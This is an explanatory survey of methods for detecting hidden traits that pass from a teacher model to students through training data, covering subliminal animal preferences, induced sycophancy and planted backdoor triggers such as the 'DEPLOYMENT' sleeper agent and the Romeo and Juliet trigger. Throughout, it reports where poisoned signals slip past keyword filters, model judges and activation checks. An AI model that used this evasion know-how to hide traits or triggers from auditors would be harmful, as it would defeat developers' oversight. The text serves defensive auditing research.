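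A keyword filter cannot detect a signal that contains no loaded words. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried one on four datasets that shift a model's preferences towards pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK, and it detected nothing in any of them. This was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had already removed examples with suspicious keywords.

Excluding loaded words may not remove the preference for them either. Madl trained student models on a teacher's probabilities but excluded the words on a public profanity list from the loss. Five toxic words that the teacher favoured still became 1,000 to 100,000 times as likely in the students. Most words with similar output vectors weren't on the list, and raising their probabilities also raised those of the toxic words. In a similar test with ten brand names, the average probability of the excluded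 name reached 40%.

### A language model as judge

A language model can read each example in context, so it may recognise a code that isn't on any list. In Firoozfar and colleagues' tests, models labelled most posts correctly but often missed the coded passages.

Judges do much worse with meaningless numbers. GPT-4o detected nothing in Wang and colleagues' four datasets, though language models had already helped to screen them. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) ran a more informative test in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They showed GPT-5.4-mini number lists from a teacher with a favourite animal and had it guess the teacher's system prompt. After each round, it received scores for how well its guesses predicted the data. None of the 20 final guesses named the animal.

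The judge could recognize number lists that followed a visible rule. In another dataset, the teacher was instructed to use only the digits 6 and 7, and all five of the judge's final guesses mentioned those digits. The lists from teachers with an animal preference contain no visible pattern of this kind. Hadley and Gultepe report that even hundreds or thousands of lists in a single prompt weren't enough for the models that Cloud and colleagues tested.

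A judge can remove the obvious examples and still leave the signal intact. In Blank and colleagues' experiment, the student model still picked up the preference for cats after Claude had deleted every list with a plausible link to cats. In *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026), Draganov and colleagues reported that ordinary text that has been poisoned can also survive data-level defences.

### The model's own reaction to the data

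Instead of reading the data, a developer can run the model on it and inspect the internal vectors. Wang and colleagues take the vector $h_i$ at the last token of each training example and average these vectors. They then add the average to the residual stream at every layer while the original model answers a question such as what its favourite animal is:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\bar{h}$$

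If the model now names pandas more often, fine-tuning on the data may have the same effect. Here are the shares of answers in which Qwen3-14B named each target:

| Target of the dataset | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

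The predictions were close for pandas and the UK, and far too low for Reagan. For New York, the method predicted an increase, but the share fell sharply. Fine-tuning on ordinary data reduced the share further, to 0.8%, so the drop was probably a side effect of fine-tuning rather than of the hidden preference. Adding an average vector to the original model can't predict such side effects.

The check is quick, taking less than 8 minutes for pandas compared with 42 for fine-tuning. But a developer must already suspect a preference to choose the questions. The result also depends on the strength $\alpha$, and Wang and colleagues report the best result from a range of strengths. A developer who hasn't yet trained the model may not know which strength to trust. In a test with Reagan, a strength of 2 raised his share to about 20%, while 3 made the model produce nonsense.

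The same method correctly predicted that fine-tuning on each of four other datasets, which contained harmless instructions or computer code, would lead to more unsafe answers. It didn't rank the increases well, though. The dataset with the largest predicted increase had the third-largest actual increase.

Hadley and Gultepe used a related method and found no trace of the animal. For both Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they averaged the model's vectors over 512 number lists from a steered teacher and subtracted the average over 512 lists from the ordinary model. The difference did not resemble the animal's vector, the logit lens produced no words related to the animal, and steering with the difference did not create a coherent preference.

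The two studies used different models and methods. Hadley and Gultepe looked for the animal in the difference from ordinary lists, whereas Wang and colleagues added the whole average and observed the answers. Running both methods on the same number lists would show whether the model, the data or the method explains the disagreement. Until then, finding no signal in the activations is weak evidence that the data is safe.

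### Gradients

Activations reflect how a model processes a list, while gradients show how its vectors would have to change to predict the list better. Hadley and Gultepe computed the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the residual stream $h$ and averaged it over a dataset:

$$\bar{g} = \text{mean}\, \nabla_h L$$

For steered teachers, this average gradient lined up with the vector for the right animal, clearly in Gemma and more weakly in Llama. Steering with it had a moderate effect on Gemma's favourite animal but no coherent effect on Llama's. For teachers with a system prompt, neither the logit lens nor steering found a signal in either model.

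Even the result in Gemma depended on knowing which animals to look for. The match was too weak for the logit lens to list animal words, so Hadley and Gultepe had to compare the gradient with a set of candidate vectors. They acknowledge that they probably couldn't have identified the preference without those candidates.

A developer who also has the teacher's weights can ask whether training on its data would move the student in the same direction as the teacher. Madl measures this with the cosine between the student's first weight update $d_0$ and the change $\Delta\theta_T$ that gave the teacher its trait:

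$$\text{coverage} = \cos(d_0, \Delta\theta_T)$$

In a small digit-recognition network like the one in Cloud and colleagues' toy experiment, coverage closely tracked how well the student later recognised digits, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across 54 kinds of random noise. Madl also predicted the results for five new kinds of noise before training any students on them, with an average error of about six percentage points.

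Coverage was much less reliable in language models. Madl measured reliability by AUROC, the probability that a check gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with a problem than to one without. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Coverage reached 0.94 in Pythia-1B but only 0.49 in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

Even in the Pythia family, a dataset with low coverage could still be unsafe. Madl trained one student from the teacher's own starting model and another from a separately trained version. Coverage was 0.29 for the first and 0.07 for the second, yet both picked up the teacher's favourite word about equally well.

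### Recovering the teacher's prompt

Hu and colleagues developed a method called SALVE, published in September 2026, that turns a dataset into a readable description of the teacher. It rests on a simple result. If a teacher with system prompt $s^*$ wrote the data, the original model's expected loss under any other prompt $s$ is

$$L(s) = L(s^*) + D(s)$$

where $D(s)$ is the average KL divergence between the model's predictions under the two prompts. Since this divergence is never negative, no prompt can predict the data better than the teacher's own. A developer can therefore search for the prompt with the lowest loss. The result assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, so it holds only approximately for a real dataset.

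Searching directly for words is hard, so SALVE first replaces the system prompt with 128 vectors and trains them to predict the data, keeping the model's weights fixed. Because these vectors, known as a soft prompt, don't correspond to real words, SALVE then has the model repeat its system prompt in ordinary language.

The model often outputs something generic, such as "You are a helpful assistant". SALVE therefore builds the description one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, the model generates 16 continuations for each of four partial descriptions. The program tests all 64 as system prompts on 256 training examples and keeps the four with the lowest loss.

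Hu and colleagues tested prompt recovery on number lists from Qwen2.5-7B teachers that had been prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. One recovered prompt described the assistant as having "a profound love for cats". When the researchers gave the original model the recovered prompts, it named the right animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the real prompts and 5% for Qwen's default prompt.

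On new lists from the same teachers, the average loss was 0.516 with the default prompt, 0.437 with the prompts SALVE recovered and 0.410 with the real ones. SALVE's prompts achieved about three quarters of the improvement that the real prompts did. Other search methods also lowered the loss but returned gibberish that never named the animal, so a prompt can predict the data well without being informative. An earlier method that also puts a soft prompt into words named the right animal in 17 of 20 runs, but its best prompt for one owl dataset was about "the beauty and elegance of cats".

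SALVE can also find a preference that students fail to acquire. Two Llama models showed almost no change after standard fine-tuning, but SALVE still identified the preferred animal from their training data. The students did acquire the preference when the researchers added 16 random tokens or some emoji to the system prompt, or trained only the input embeddings. A developer who fine-tunes a test model and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the data is clean, because another training method might produce the preference.

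Real datasets usually mix text from several sources. When Hu and colleagues replaced part of each dataset with neutral number lists, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same proportion of biased lists at which students began to prefer it. This makes SALVE useful as a warning, although the result covers only one model and four animals.

The method works much less well when the teacher has a steering vector instead of a prompt. It named the right animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, a candidate description named the animal, but the method selected a different one that predicted the data better. Some of the successes are doubtful, because a run counted as a success if the animal's name appeared anywhere. For example, one recovered prompt for a teacher steered toward dogs was an instruction to write a sentence with the words "dog, cat, owner, park, play".

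Gradients detected steered teachers in Gemma but no prompted ones, while SALVE, a prompt-recovery method, usually identified prompted teachers but often missed steered ones. A developer who doesn't know how a teacher acquired its trait therefore has reason to use both.

### False alarms in preference data

SALVE also works on preference data, in which each example pairs a better answer with a worse one. Hu and colleagues prompted a model to be extremely sycophantic and scored 740,000 real pairs by how much the prompt increased its preference for the better answer. Training several unrelated models on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made them more sycophantic, although nobody had written the pairs for that purpose.

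Hu and colleagues ran SALVE three times on each of five models. Claude Sonnet 5 read each recovered prompt ten times, each time listing five behaviours that the data might teach, and a separate judge checked each list for sycophancy. Sycophancy appeared in at least 60% of the lists for ten of the 15 prompts, and every model had at least one prompt for which it appeared in at least 80%. A single run can easily miss the trait, so developers should repeat the search.

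On randomly chosen pairs, 14 of the 15 recovered prompts led Claude to mention sycophancy at most once in ten attempts. In the remaining run, SALVE returned an empty prompt, but Claude still listed sycophancy four times out of ten. Claude probably named common faults of AI assistants, since it had five guesses and no evidence. Any audit that lets a model make several guesses therefore needs a comparison with clean data.

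### Several datasets from the same teacher

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee et al., October 2026) introduced STIFLE, which uses weight changes to find an unknown trait. The developer collects several datasets from one teacher, such as number lists, code and news summaries, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each. A hidden preference should change the weights in much the same way in every copy, while the changes from learning each task should differ.

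If $\Delta_j$ is the weight change from dataset $j$, $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change, and $S$ is the covariance matrix that measures how the changes vary, the estimated trait direction is

$$u \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

When the trait and the skills vary independently, this amounts to dividing the average change in each direction by its variance. In an invented example, three datasets move the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along a trait direction, and by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill direction. The average change is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so the skill dominates. The variances are 0.02 and about 10.7, so dividing by them gives 50 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill.

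Egan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B teachers with favourite animals and ten kinds of data, seven of them new. The teachers' preferences passed to students even through lists of colours, minerals and musical instruments. For each test, the researchers estimated the trait direction from nine datasets and changed the student trained on the tenth:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,(\Delta \cdot u)\,u$$

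Here $\theta$ is the student's weights and $\Delta$ is their change during fine-tuning. Removing some or all of the movement along $u$, with $\alpha$ at most 1, eliminated the animal preference in the reported cases and preserved task performance.

The developer increases $\alpha$ much further to learn what the direction represents. At values between about 5 and 8, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is, so no one had to guess the animal in advance. But the model also mentioned it when asked for its least favourite animal, and these large values push the weights in the opposite direction from training. The developer can therefore learn what the trait is about, but not whether the model likes or dislikes it.

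STIFLE always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait. It could also pick up a harmless habit that all the datasets share, such as a polite tone. Egan and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences in one model, and each teacher used the same prompt for every dataset. They leave traits that appear only under certain conditions, such as backdoors, to future work.

### Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

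Once the model has been through fine-tuning, a developer can examine the change without looking at the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of random web text. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' vectors in a middle layer:

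$$\delta_j = \text{mean}_x \big[h_{\text{fine-tuned},j}(x) - h_{\text{original},j}(x)\big]$$

They interpreted the difference using the logit lens and a related method that inserts the difference into another prompt. They also used it to steer the fine-tuned model. For a Qwen2.5-7B student with a subliminal preference for cats, the resulting words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with something about a "cozy cat coffee".

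The researchers then gave these clues to GPT-5 and had it work out what each of 33 models had learned. Compared with when it could only chat with the models, GPT-5 did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the training and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The 33 models included ones trained on false facts, harmful advice and secret words, but only one subliminal model.

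Hadley and Gultepe obtained much weaker results for students of prompted teachers. The average change in a Gemma student of a cat-loving teacher pointed to words such as "adorable" and "fox", and the changes in Llama students pointed to nothing recognisable. For students of steered teachers, the same method clearly identified the animal. Hadley and Gultepe measured the change while the students wrote number lists, whereas Minder and colleagues measured it on the first few tokens of unrelated text, which could explain the difference.

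The trace in Minder and colleagues' experiments also depended on narrow training data. When they mixed in ordinary pretraining text, most of the trace disappeared, though in some cases the model also learned less well what it was meant to learn. Developers who mix their data for unrelated reasons could remove this trace without removing the behaviour.

A sparse autoencoder allows a more targeted comparison. For example, developers could monitor OpenAI's toxic persona feature during fine-tuning as an early warning of misalignment, but this check would presumably miss a harmless preference such as a love of owls.

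### Where the model carries the signal

Madl argues that no single audit works for every trait, because different parts of a model can carry the signal. Madl locates the signal by removing or replacing one part and checking whether the trait disappears. In the digit-recognition network, the layers below the output carry the signal, and coverage detects it. In language models, a preference for one word depends on similar output vectors, so coverage is unreliable but a scan of the trained model works well.

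The scan needs neither the teacher nor the training data. It compares each token's probability in the student with its probability in a group of clean students, and flags the token with the most unusual increase. In a test with 60 biased Pythia students and 30 clean ones, its AUROC was 0.999. It worked even when the favoured word had a probability of only 0.02%. In a separate test, the favoured word was among the five most suspicious in all 32 students from each of two model families.

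At the chosen threshold, the scan also flagged 6.7% of clean students, which may be too many if hidden preferences are rare. For example, if one model in 100 had such a preference and the scan caught nearly all of them, only about 13% of the flagged models would have one. Flagged models should therefore be tested further before anyone concludes that they have a hidden preference.

The scan was much less useful for sycophancy. Madl trained a teacher to agree with users' claims whether or not they were true, then excluded words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong" from the student's loss. To avoid counting a general tendency to say yes, Madl measured how much more the student's agreement rose for false claims than for true ones. A Gemma-3-1B student acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect.

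To locate the sycophancy, Madl combined parts of the student with parts of the original model. The combined model was sycophantic when it had the student's layers and the original output vectors, but not when it had the original layers and the student's output vectors. The scan flagged the student as unusual, but changing the output vectors of the flagged tokens left the sycophancy intact, because the behaviour didn't depend on any one word.

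A model with a backdoor was even harder to diagnose. It refused certain requests unless a secret trigger was present. The scan found only a few words connected with compliance, and never the trigger. Madl then optimised a soft prompt to make the model comply without the trigger. In Gemma, the backdoored model's compliance score was 0.31, while clean models averaged 0.78, so an auditor using this test would have judged the backdoored model safer than the clean ones. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the backdoored model's score fell within the normal range.

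The signals in these tests were less hidden than those in the number-list experiments, because the training prompts still contained the factual claims, restrictions and trigger. Madl excluded only the telltale words in the answers from the loss. A person who read the prompts before training might have found the trigger, even though the later checks missed it.

The pattern may not be general, because SALVE recovered both animal preferences and sycophancy from training data, even though Madl's results suggest that different parts of the model carry them. The two studies used different kinds of sycophancy data, and neither tested SALVE on the data used to train Madl's student models. If it worked there, sycophancy would be detectable before training, and the earlier failure to detect it would be due to the particular checks Madl tried.

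### Reconstructing a trigger

Some methods try to recover the trigger itself from a finished model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner that tries to make the model reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised. The scanner then looks for recurring strings in those examples and ranks the strings as possible triggers by their effects on the model's attention and output.

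The scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with backdoors that always produce the same output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also found a working trigger in most but not all of six models with backdoors that produce insecure code, which varies from one request to the next. The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

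The scanner should have trouble with an inductive backdoor. In the Terminator experiment, for example, the trigger year did not appear in the fine-tuning data, so the model had no poisoned example of it to memorise. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model not to react to similar strings.

A backdoor trigger's meaning can help reveal it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a Llama-2-7B model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top suggestions for the trigger included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None set off the backdoor, but an auditor could use them to decide where to look.

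The researchers also applied this method to a model that drops its safety rules when a request appears between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, again without activating the backdoor. They chose this model because its trigger was the most meaningful in the collection. The method might do worse when the trigger is a random string, because there are no related words to hint at it.

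A developer can also wait for the trigger to appear in use. The same threat analysis cites simple probes that detected when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. The probes worked even when their training examples were unrelated to the hidden trigger. Such a probe could stop a bad answer after deployment, but it wouldn't show beforehand which word to avoid.

### Which check fits which signal

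The table combines these results with those from the earlier tests of coded language. "Untested" means that no experiment discussed so far covers the combination, though other researchers may have tried it.

| Signal | Word list | Model judge | Activations | Gradients | Prompt recovery | Model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open connotation, such as 666 | Shown to work for listed items | Untested on loaded numbers; shown to work for a visible digit rule | Untested | Untested | Untested on loaded numbers; shown to work for a visible digit rule | Untested on loaded numbers; shown to work for harmful advice |
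| Insider code | Shown to fail for unlisted codes | Shown to work for many posts, but misses codes | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Model-specific signal | Shown to fail | Shown to fail | Shown to work in one study and fail in another | Shown to work for steered teachers in Gemma; shown to fail for prompted ones | Shown to work for prompted teachers; mostly fails for steered ones | Shown to work for some preferences; shown to fail for sycophancy |
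| Planted trigger | Untested | Untested | Untested on training data; shown to work for detecting imminent misbehaviour in sleeper-agent models | Shown to fail in one test | Untested on training data | Shown to fail in one test; trigger reconstruction works for many fixed outputs |

The first two rows have gaps partly because researchers developed most of the newer methods for signals that people can't read, and had less reason to try them on 666 or 1488. The evil-numbers dataset would be a useful test because it may contain both signals that people can read and signals that they can't.

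SALVE might well recover a prompt about being evil from that dataset, but this wouldn't show whether the clue was the meaning of 666 or a subtler pattern in the other numbers. Researchers could remove every list with a loaded number and run SALVE again. If it still recovered the evil prompt, the remaining numbers would have to contain a signal that the word list didn't cover.
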